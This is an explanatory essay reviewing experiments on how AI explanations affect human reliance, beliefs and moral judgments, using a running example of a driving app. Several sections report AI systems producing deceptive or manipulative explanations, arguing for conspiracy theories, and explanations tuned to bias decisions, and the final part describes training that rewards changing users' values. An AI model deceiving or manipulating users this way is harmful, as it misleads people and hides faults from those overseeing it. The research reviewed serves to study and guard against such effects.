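By 2021, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, an explanation that only made people follow its advice more often would look helpful.

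Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short expert-written argument for the logic question.

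People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant gain. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the questions it got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

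Another method added an argument for the second-best answer only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data from the logic questions and found that participants followed the AI too often but lost very little by doing so. Most of their loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, like the driver who follows her app on event days.

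Vasconcelos and colleagues then looked for conditions in which explanations reduce overreliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the problem, so people had little reason to check it.

In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the explanation condition, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, because checking a highlighted route is much easier than solving a maze of that size.

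The other studies supported the same account. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and a highlighted line is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up". Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

An AI's advice on solving a maze is easy to check because a wrong route always contains a visible mistake. Advice from a driving app that shows the travel times and the value it puts on scenery is also fairly easy to check, since a driver can redo the sum. A paragraph recommending a drug is much harder to check because the reader may need the knowledge she hoped to get from the AI.

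### Medical students and fluent explanations

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested explanations of this kind on 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs. She then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. The model was right on 73% of the questions in the test bank, and the students averaged 62% on a preliminary test. The 3,855 decisions gave a clear pattern. When the AI was right, an explanation raised the probability that students gave to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, an explanation lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Since the AI was usually right, the net effect was positive:

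0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

The loss was largest among students who started with the right answer. When the AI contradicted them, they gave the correct drug 35.7% on average without an explanation and 21.3% with one. When the AI was right, students who had started with a wrong answer benefited most from explanations, and their figure rose from 74.6% to 88.4%.

To explain the pattern, Khanna and colleagues add a persuasiveness weight to Bayes's rule. Let *p* be the probability that a student first gives to the drug the AI then recommends, and μ the AI's accuracy. Her updated probability for that drug is

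*p*μ*e*^(λ*q*) / [*p*μ*e*^(λ*q*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − μ)/4]

*q* is how good the explanation seems to her, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly that impression sways her. The 4 is the number of other drugs. Without an explanation, the weight *e*^(λ*q*) is 1, and a student who starts out 30% confident in a drug should move to 82% when an AI with 73% accuracy recommends it. If an explanation doubles the weight, she moves to 90%.

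The model assumes that explanations sound equally good whether the AI is right or wrong, because a language model writes them from the same observations that produced its answer. A rational student would then ignore how good an explanation sounds, since that would be unrelated to whether the advice is correct. A student who is swayed by it does better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong.

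Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. With explanations, this figure averaged 88% when the AI was right and 79% when it was wrong, both above its true accuracy of 73%. Without explanations, the averages were already 84% and 76%, so explanations account for only a few percentage points of the excess. Some of the excess may also be reasonable, because if the correct explanations did contain better arguments, a student who recognised this should have moved further than the AI's average accuracy would justify.

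Half of the students saw a single recommendation. The others saw the AI's two best options with a probability for each, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. The researchers had expected the second format to make students more cautious.

| Advice | Probability given to the correct drug, AI right | Probability given to the correct drug, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug, no explanation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
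| One drug, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, no explanation | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they saw a single drug, though the smaller loss was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities amplify the harm. The table supports a milder reading, because students who saw probabilities still did better on the AI's mistakes than students who saw a single drug, even when both groups read explanations. The explanations reduced this advantage from 7.8 points to 4.3. Both estimates of the loss are also imprecise, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

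### Explaining only some of the advice

A designer might want to show explanations selectively if they help with good advice and hurt with bad advice. Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining everything gains 3.3 points, explaining only when the AI is confident gains 4.4, and explaining only to students with below-median accuracy gains 4.7. Assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, they use a simple model to value these policies at $1.82 billion, $2.42 billion, and $2.59 billion a year, respectively.

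The dollar figures are unreliable even as model estimates. An extra 3.3% of 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 each, is worth about $180 billion, a hundred times the published figure.

The ranking of the policies has a more serious problem, because the 4.7 points are the gain among only the weaker students, who make up half of the group. If the other half get no explanations and gain nothing, the average over all students would be about 2.4 points, which is less than the 3.3 from explaining to everyone. The 4.4 points also appear to cover only the 52% of cases in which the AI was confident enough, which would make the gain about 2.3 points over all cases. On these data, explaining everything does better than either selective policy.

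A narrower policy for people who are accurate but unsure of themselves may still be worth testing. Students in this group gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.7. The analysis was exploratory and the group was small, and a hospital would need to know which of its doctors fit this description.

### More compliance without better decisions

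Explanations don't always produce even a modest net gain. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people either to predict whether a student would pass a class or to judge whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o gave a prediction, either alone or with an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

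Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.44). Further analysis suggested this was because explanations increased how often participants followed wrong advice at least as much as how often they followed correct advice. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

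More forceful wording did not increase reliance. The extremely persuasive explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language. Reliance seemed to fall again among the people who read them, and these people also took longer to decide. An ordinary, neutral paragraph was enough to make people more compliant, so removing sales talk from an app's explanations would not solve the problem.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied how people make a real-world decision, choosing promising ideas. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ideas that address social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other evaluators screened 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. The study compared evaluators who worked without AI, those who saw only a language model's recommendations, and those who saw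 the same recommendations with a written justification.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in a recent version of the study, recommendations improved evaluators' decisions only when they came without justifications, even though evaluators followed justified recommendations more often. Evaluators were especially likely to follow justified advice to reject an idea, so they rejected more ideas that an independent expert panel would have kept. The researchers conclude that the justifications replaced evaluators' own checking and discouraged them from overriding bad advice.

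"Better" here means closer to the panel's verdict, and a panel can be wrong about which ideas will succeed. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) points out that nobody can observe how a rejected idea would have turned out if it was never built. Based on the experiment, it suggests withholding reasons when people use AI to screen ideas, and calls for research into explanations that keep evaluators thinking critically. Doctors may face a similar choice. DHInsights (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged images of skin lesions, and says that adding explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

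Withholding reasons has a drawback that none of these experiments measured. If the model penalises ideas from small organisations, for example, an evaluator who sees only "reject" cannot discover or report it.

### Explanations meant to mislead

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations designed to deceive, whereas the AI's explanations in the earlier experiments were sincere attempts to justify its answers. The researchers collected 11,780 judgements from 589 people on whether news headlines were true. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than the same wrong verdicts did without an explanation. Logically invalid explanations were less deceptive because participants found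 them less credible, but this would not protect people from a valid argument with a false premise.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it. A version without safety training raised belief by 13.7 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The standard version was about as effective, at 11.9 and 12.9 points. Participants rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

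In a third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to persuade people with only accurate, truthful arguments. Arguing for the conspiracy now raised belief by only 4.8 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.2. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't. It often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. It was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory.

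An accuracy instruction is easy to add, and this is good evidence that it helps. It did not remove the effect, though, because the model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Across all three experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the conspiracy by 8 to 13 points. A navigation app under the same instruction could still mention only the minutes saved. Also, a company that wanted to mislead people would leave the instruction out.

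Correction worked well. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately and included an admission of deceit, which real deceivers rarely provide.

### When people trust the machine too little

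People can also make the opposite mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament with 16 AI agents. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer. Teams made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt the AI's advice.

The teams used the advice well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored only 77.6%. Both overreliance and underreliance were rare, but underreliance was more common. When teams started with a wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct one from an AI 3.9% of the time, and when they started with a right answer, they gave it up for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time.

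Agreement between answers mattered a great deal, and explanations seem to have mattered less. When one of the AIs repeated a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, overreliance rose above 10%. From recordings of the games, the researchers judged that teams relied on agreement in about 55% of the cases where they revised a guess, and on an explanation in 4%.

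Teams did not always trust the explanations most likely to be right. Players favoured explanations that quoted the question or resembled it in wording, but coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs of a correct answer. Of the leading features, only pointing to specific evidence in the question predicted both trust and correctness.

These results show that people don't always defer to machines, but they don't show that explanations protect against overreliance, because every team saw explanations and there was no comparison group. The players were also experts who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, discussed it with teammates and learned over several rounds which AIs to trust, advantages that a driver glancing at her phone mostly lacks.

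The same players also trusted the AIs too much in another part of the game, where an AI could answer for the team unless they muted it. In hindsight, 73% of their decisions to mute an AI came later than the best moment. Judging an answer after seeing it seems easier than judging in advance when to let an AI act alone.

### Wrong answers and changed wants

A medical student who accepts the wrong drug after reading a fluent explanation still wants the patient to recover. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, accurate answers earned students money and increased a donation to patients, and nothing suggests that explanations made them care less about either. Instead, they came to believe that the wrong drug would work. Similarly, a person in a maze who follows a highlighted line to the wrong exit still wants to get out.

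Overreliance therefore isn't evidence of a value change, but it does show one way a faulty system can go uncorrected. When a student gives up a correct answer because the AI's explanation sounds better, the hospital misses a disagreement that might have revealed the AI's mistake. The same can happen when the fault is in the system's objective, because a driver who assumes the app has good reasons for choosing the motorway won't complain about how much weight it gives to scenery.

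Her case is harder to score than a quiz question because there is no correct answer for how much a view is worth, and her acceptance alone does not show whether she trusted the app or stopped caring about the sea. A similar problem arises with the evaluators at MIT Solve. An evaluator who rejects an unusual idea after reading the AI's justification may have formed a false belief about whether it would work. Or the evaluator may now give feasibility more weight than originality, and would then reject the idea even if every fact in the justification were true.

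## Evidence that explanations shift criteria and values

To tell whether the evaluators at MIT Solve had formed false beliefs or new priorities, researchers would have to measure how much weight the evaluators gave each consideration before and after reading the AI's justifications. Several experiments do part of this. Some measure how people weigh clues about a fact, which is only loosely related to what they want. Others measure moral judgments, which are more closely related.

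### Borrowers and apartments

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) asked whether people who see how a model weighs its inputs start to weigh them the same way. In their first study, 607 laypeople played a game in which an investor could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. If the borrower repaid, the investor ended up with 20 units, and otherwise with nothing. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay, and participants saw ten traits of each, such as patience and competitiveness.

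Each participant made decisions about 10 borrowers alone, then about 20 more with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then about the first 10 again without help. Some saw only the predictions. Others also saw a coloured bar for each trait, showing how much that trait had raised or lowered the prediction. Bauer and colleagues used the decisions to work out how much weight participants gave to each trait and how much of the change in those weights was due to the explanations.

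| Trait | Its role in the AI's predictions | Change in participants' weight while they saw explanations | Change afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Counts strongly against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Counts strongly for repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost none | −45% | No significant change |

Participants had relied most on agreeableness before they used the AI, and they went back to doing so once the explanation bars were gone. They kept the changes that agreed with their existing beliefs. People who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change in the weight they gave any factor.

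The new weights made decisions worse. In the last round, people who had seen explanations chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. They had become too reluctant to invest in very competitive borrowers, including ones who would have repaid.

In the second study, 153 property professionals estimated the price per square metre of apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. This time the researchers asked directly how many euros each attribute added or subtracted. Professionals who saw predictions with explanations changed these estimates by 299 euros on average, compared with about 165 euros both for those who saw predictions without explanations and for those who had no help.

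Bauer and colleagues describe an expert's new belief as a mixture:

new belief = *a* × old belief + (1 − *a*) × figure in the explanation

Seeing explanations led experts to shift about 25 percentage points of weight from their old beliefs to the explanations. If an expert thinks a balcony adds 200 euros and the explanation puts it at 600, her estimate ends up about 100 euros higher than it would have been without the explanation. Experts who were confident in their old beliefs were more selective, giving the explanation a weight of about 0.45 if it pointed in the same direction as their belief and about 0.15 if it pointed the other way.

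Each expert then priced one apartment without any help in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had linked Green voters with higher prices. For a Chemnitz district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations gave an average price of 3,140 euros, compared with 4,752 euros among those who had worked alone. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were 6,092 and 5,231 euros. The second difference was only marginally significant, and with one apartment per expert, the sizes of both differences are rough. Still, the experts who had seen explanations seem to have applied the link between Green voters and prices to a market where nobody had shown that it held.

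These are changes in belief. An investor who becomes warier of competitive people still wants her money back, and an estate agent can think that Green voters raise prices without caring how anyone votes. The first study leaves a little doubt because its weights are inferred from choices, and some participants may instead have come to dislike funding competitive people. The second study removes most of that doubt because participants stated their beliefs in euros.

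The results are still relevant to values because they show that people can adopt a machine's weights and go on using them elsewhere. A driver who sees "scenery: worth 10 minutes" beside every route might start to judge train journeys that way too. Bauer and colleagues did not test whether weights on tastes spread as weights on clues do.

### Explanations that match the user's own criteria

In Bauer and colleagues' experiments, the explanations described the AI's reasoning, and people shifted their own reasoning towards it. Designers can also tailor explanations to the user. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) kept an AI's predictions the same and changed only which criteria the explanations stressed.

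Their 167 participants first made decisions without help, and the researchers estimated each person's criteria from the answers. In the next 50 trials, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation, and decided again. The explanation blended two sets of criteria:

criteria shown = (1 − α) × the AI's criteria + α × the user's criteria

At α = 0 the explanation was the original one, and at α = 1 it reflected only what the user herself considered important. If our driver has a scenery weight of 3 and her app has a weight of 1, then at α = 0.5 the explanation would show a point of scenery counting as two minutes. At α = 1 it would show her own weight of 3, though the app would still send her down the motorway. She could catch the mismatch by redoing the sum, but few real explanations are that easy to check.

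The effect depended on the task. Participants judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75. When they judged whether someone would want a second date, agreement was already higher at α = 0.25. When they judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose. Yang and colleagues also report that matching explanations to users made participants more uniformly susceptible to the AI's advice.

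This can happen without anyone's criteria changing. The AI's criteria stayed the same, and users' criteria may well have too, but the explanation hid the difference between them. For someone trying to correct a faulty objective, that is about as bad as a value change. The driver would still want to see the sea but wouldn't know that the app didn't take that into account.

The result for reoffending is harder to interpret. Participants may have been more careful because someone's freedom was at stake, and their steady decisions are reassuring. But explanations that misdescribed the AI made them trust it more, and they might act on that trust later.

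After the trials, Yang and colleagues explained to participants how the explanations had been adjusted to suit the reader and asked for their opinions of the practice. In the high-stakes setting, 71.8% objected to it. Participants were more tolerant in subjective or low-stakes settings such as dating, but they still expected to be told. In the high-stakes setting, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary and 64.7% said it should be mandatory.

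### Explanations optimised for a decision

A designer who wants a particular decision doesn't have to guess which explanation will produce it. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, automated the search:

1. They recorded the decisions of 272 people who had seen an AI's predictions with explanations. The people judged incomes, reoffending, political bias in texts, or toxic language.
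2. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. The networks were right 65% to 79% of the time.
3. They chose a target decision, began with random importance scores, and adjusted the scores until the network predicted that a person would make that decision. The scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation.

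The procedure never examines the AI whose output it supposedly explains, so the scores contain no information about the AI's reasoning beyond the answer it gave.

Li and Yin first acted as an attacker who uses explanations to bias people's decisions. In the income task, they aimed to make people judge men as high earners and women as low earners. In the reoffending task, they aimed to make people judge Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to. New participants who saw these explanations made less fair decisions than people who saw ordinary ones, although everyone received the same predictions. However, Li and Yin found an effect on only one of their two fairness measures in each task, and in the toxicity task that effect was only marginally significant.

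They then used the same method to help people. The target now combined the person's own decision, made without the AI, with the AI's recommendation, which tends to be more accurate than using either alone. Accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than the ordinary ones, whether the purpose was harmful or benign. Explanations altered for a benign purpose don't always help, though. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) reanalyses the research team's own data on Nudge-XAI, another method that biases explanations to lead people to better decisions. The biased explanations helped users who followed the AI but pushed some who distrusted it towards the opposite of its advice.

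Li and Yin's participants may have become more prejudiced, or they may only have misjudged the cases in front of them. They had an AI's help with every decision after the five practice cases at the start. A final unaided round, like the one in Bauer and colleagues' study, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

Whether to kill one person to save five is largely a question of values, unlike whether a person will repay a loan, which is a question of fact. A shift in someone's answer to the moral question therefore comes closer to a change in what they want.

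Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave people a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless they push a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw several sentences of argument. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT for some participants and to an unnamed moral advisor for others. They analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was.

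| Advice | Would push, after advice to sacrifice one | Would push, after advice not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| From ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| From a moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| From a moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice greatly influenced participants, but giving reasons for it had no detectable additional effect. Participants did find advice with reasons more plausible. When the advice came from ChatGPT, they rated its plausibility 3.95 with reasons and 3.29 without, on a scale from 0 to 6. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out and then persuade themselves that the advice was sound.

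This makes it risky to credit an explanation with a change in someone's judgment. An experiment that only compared explained advice with no advice would have found a large effect here, even though a recommendation without an explanation would have had the same effect.

The answers also don't establish that anyone's values changed. Each person judged one imaginary case once, right after reading the advice. Someone who answered "push" may have deferred to the advisor for the moment without giving five lives any more weight than before. Every group received advice, so the figures show the difference between the two recommendations' effects but not how far either moved people from their own view.

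Krügel and colleagues' result appears to conflict with that of Bauer and colleagues, who found that only explanations had a lasting effect, perhaps because the studies measured different things. A verdict without an explanation is enough to settle the current case, but it gives people little to apply to the next one. An argument that lives should be added up could influence many later judgments. Krügel and colleagues could have tested this by asking the same participants about a second dilemma without advice.

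### Five-minute conversations about right and wrong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was about 23. Each rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. After rating a scenario, participants chatted with an AI for five minutes and rated the scenario again. The researchers asked them again later.

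In four of the eight conversations, the AI discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. It was instructed to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5. In the other four, a second chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 people rated all the scenarios again.

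| Ratings | People | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| AI argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that short conversations with AI can durably alter core moral values. The numbers support a more modest conclusion.

The biggest change, towards strictness, comes from 26 of the 47 people who returned. The AI never argued for strictness with the other 21, because they hadn't given a low rating to any of their four persuasion scenarios. Everyone in the group of 26 had also rated at least one of the four above 5, so each person's strictness score is based on at most three scenarios.

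The design is also vulnerable to regression to the mean. Because ratings are noisy, people who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, and those who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one, even if nothing happens in between. The AI argued down from high ratings and up from low ones, so this drift looks the same as successful persuasion. The drift doesn't show up in the control average, which combines high and low ratings that move in opposite directions.

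Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings into high and low ones. Over the few minutes of the chat, the persuaded ratings changed significantly and the matching controls did not, which is decent evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings also fell significantly, while the ratings that the AI had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them shrank. The researchers interpreted this as persistence because the persuaded ratings did not move back, but they tested the two periods separately. To show how much persuasion remained, they would need to compare the total change from first rating to last between the persuaded ratings and the matching controls.

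The paper also describes the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the ratings just after the chat and two weeks later did not differ significantly. Regression to the mean would produce a small drift in that direction anyway.

Another problem is that the AI always argued towards the middle of the scale, except when someone started there. Thinking about a scenario from several sides for five minutes might moderate people's views regardless of what the AI argued. The comparison cannot rule this out, because people in the control condition spent those minutes on the topic of cats and dogs. A neutral discussion of the same scenario would have been a better control.

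The AI may also have changed what people believed about the scenarios. Its instructions suggested citing foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences when arguing for strictness, and motives and pressure when arguing for leniency. A single sentence about a father and son omits many details, which people have to imagine. Someone who imagines that the son has no other prospects may give a more lenient rating without changing her view of parental pressure. Ratings of how much punishment people deserved changed much less consistently, and overall the difference from the control condition had disappeared after two weeks.

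Teng and colleagues also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them, and the researchers could have asked participants directly whether they noticed.

Even if every change lasted, this was persuasion rather than explanation. The AI had made no recommendation to explain, and it was instructed to hide which way it was pushing. An app that explains why it recommends the motorway may have much less influence, or it may have more because drivers have a reason to listen to it.

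### When an explanation makes people override the machine

An explanation can also help people act on values they already hold. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of $10,000. The study had 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). They saw pairs of unemployed applicants, one classed by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. They could follow the AI and fund the safer applicant, or override it and treat both equally.

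Some explanations revealed that the AI had counted an applicant's race and gender against her. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study, this made participants 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to choose an equal allocation. That implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so most people still didn't override the AI. The effect remained when Chan controlled for how accurate participants thought the AI was. Participants seem to have objected to how the AI reached its answer, even when they accepted that the answer was profitable.

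Here the explanation revealed something about the machine, and people used their own standards to reject its recommendation. The driver does the same if she takes the coast road after learning that the app gives scenery little weight.

But people don't always want such explanations. Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus of $0.50 and others $1 if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the AI's predictions, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid its explanations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes an earlier version of the study, this gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the information on race and gender. Participants apparently avoided learning about discrimination that might have obliged them to give up money.

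Other participants disapproved of people who had a stake in repayment and accepted biased recommendations. When they could reduce these people's bonuses, they took away 13.3% of earnings on average, Altiorem reports. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether the AI used race and gender.

People can also skip explanations because they don't see how they would help. In a second experiment, participants could pay to learn whether the AI had called a loan risky because of the applicant's two-year gap in employment. They then learned for free that the applicant had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, the AI was probably wrong. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% once the researchers explained this logic to them.

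### Measuring a change in what someone wants

Research on recommender systems, which suggest things like books and films, offers a starting point for a better measure. In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney proposed comparing the rating a person gives an item after reading an explanation with the rating she gives after trying it. If the explanation oversold the item, the first rating will be higher.

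We can apply this to the driver by asking her to rate the coast road after the app's explanation and again after driving it. The difference between the two ratings reveals only some kinds of influence.

| What the explanation did | Her rating after the explanation | Her rating after the drive | Gap | Her scenery weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported roadworks | −60 | −60 | 0 | 3 |
| Invented roadworks | −60 | −30 | 30 | 3 |
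| Lowered her weight on scenery | −50 | −50 | 0 | 1 |

A false fact creates a gap between how much she expects to like the drive and how much she does, because the drive exposes the error, but a change in how much she values scenery creates no such gap. She judges the drive by her new weight for scenery and finds it as disappointing as she expected. This measure therefore can't distinguish an app that changed her taste from one that told her the truth. To tell them apart, we also need to know how much weight she gave scenery before and after the explanation.

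We can measure the weight by offering her pairs of imaginary routes with every fact fixed. One route takes 40 minutes and has no scenery. The other has 10 points of scenery and takes a few minutes longer each time we ask. If she switches to the plain route when the difference reaches 30 minutes, her weight is 3 minutes per point. News of roadworks should not affect these answers, because the questions state how long each route takes. We would ask separately what she believes about the real roads, as Manski recommends for expectations.

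The weight could still fall because her beliefs changed, for example if she learned that sea views don't relax her after all. To rule this out, the questions would have to state how relaxing each route is, or the researchers would have to ask what she believes about that too.

### An experiment to isolate a value change

An experiment on model reconciliation could use this measure to find out whether explanations change what people want. It might go as follows:

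1. Measure each participant's scenery weight and her beliefs about the roads.
2. Assign her at random to an app with a scenery weight of 1 or 5, whatever her own weight is.
3. Let her use the app for several trips. Again at random, it gives her bare recommendations, recommendations with its weight disclosed, or full explanations that present its formula as a sensible way to judge a trip.
4. Take the app away and measure her weight again, at once and two weeks later, for car journeys and for something else, such as trains.
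5. Tell her that the app's weight was arbitrary, and measure her weight one last time.

For each kind of message, the quantity of interest is

*S* = average weight of people whose app used 5 − average weight of people whose app used 1

People are randomly assigned to an app, so regression to the mean affects both groups equally and cancels out of *S*, as does any general effect of thinking about scenery. Suppose *S* is 0.2 for bare recommendations, 0.4 with disclosure of the weight, and 1.0 with full explanations. Presenting the formula as a good way to judge trips would then account for 0.6 of the shift, beyond the effect of learning the weight.

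The last step helps separate a value change from a mistaken inference. A driver may take the app's weight as a sign of what most people enjoy and revise her guess about her own taste. If so, she should return to her old weight once she hears that the number was arbitrary. If she doesn't, it is more likely that her values changed, though she may also want to look consistent. The test would be stronger if her choices had consequences, for instance if she had to make one of the journeys she picked.

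If weights have a standard deviation of 1.5, such an experiment would need about 200 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6. Measuring weights beforehand would lower that number somewhat, but 26 would still be far too few.

No experiment described above has all of these parts, but several have some of them.

| Experiment | What it measured | Same people measured before and after? | Advice without reasons for comparison? | Direction of influence set at random? | Later test without the AI? |
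|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues | Weights on clues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in the same session |
| Krügel and colleagues | One moral judgment | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral ratings | Yes | No | No, except for ratings of 5 | Yes, after two weeks |

In the loan study's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), one explanation vaguely describes how the AI works, another adds the financial reasons for its prediction, and a third also adds the parts played by race and gender. The driver's explanations could be built up in the same way, starting with travel times, then adding the weight the app uses, and then the claim that this weight is sensible. This would show at which point, if any, people begin to want something different.

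## Why training can reward changing the user

A commercial app can push its users in a direction that nobody chose, unlike an app in an experiment, where a researcher chooses the direction. Suppose the company behind the driver's app generates several explanations for each route, records which ones drivers approve of, and trains the app to produce more like them. Some drivers approve because they learned about roadworks from an explanation. Others approve because weeks of messages about minutes saved have made them care less about the sea. Training reinforces whatever produced the approval in either case.

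### The path through the user's opinion

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to look for this problem before training a system. It uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One point in the diagram is the system's decision, another is its reward, and the rest are facts about the world. The system has a control incentive on one of these facts if its decision can change the fact and the change would affect its reward.

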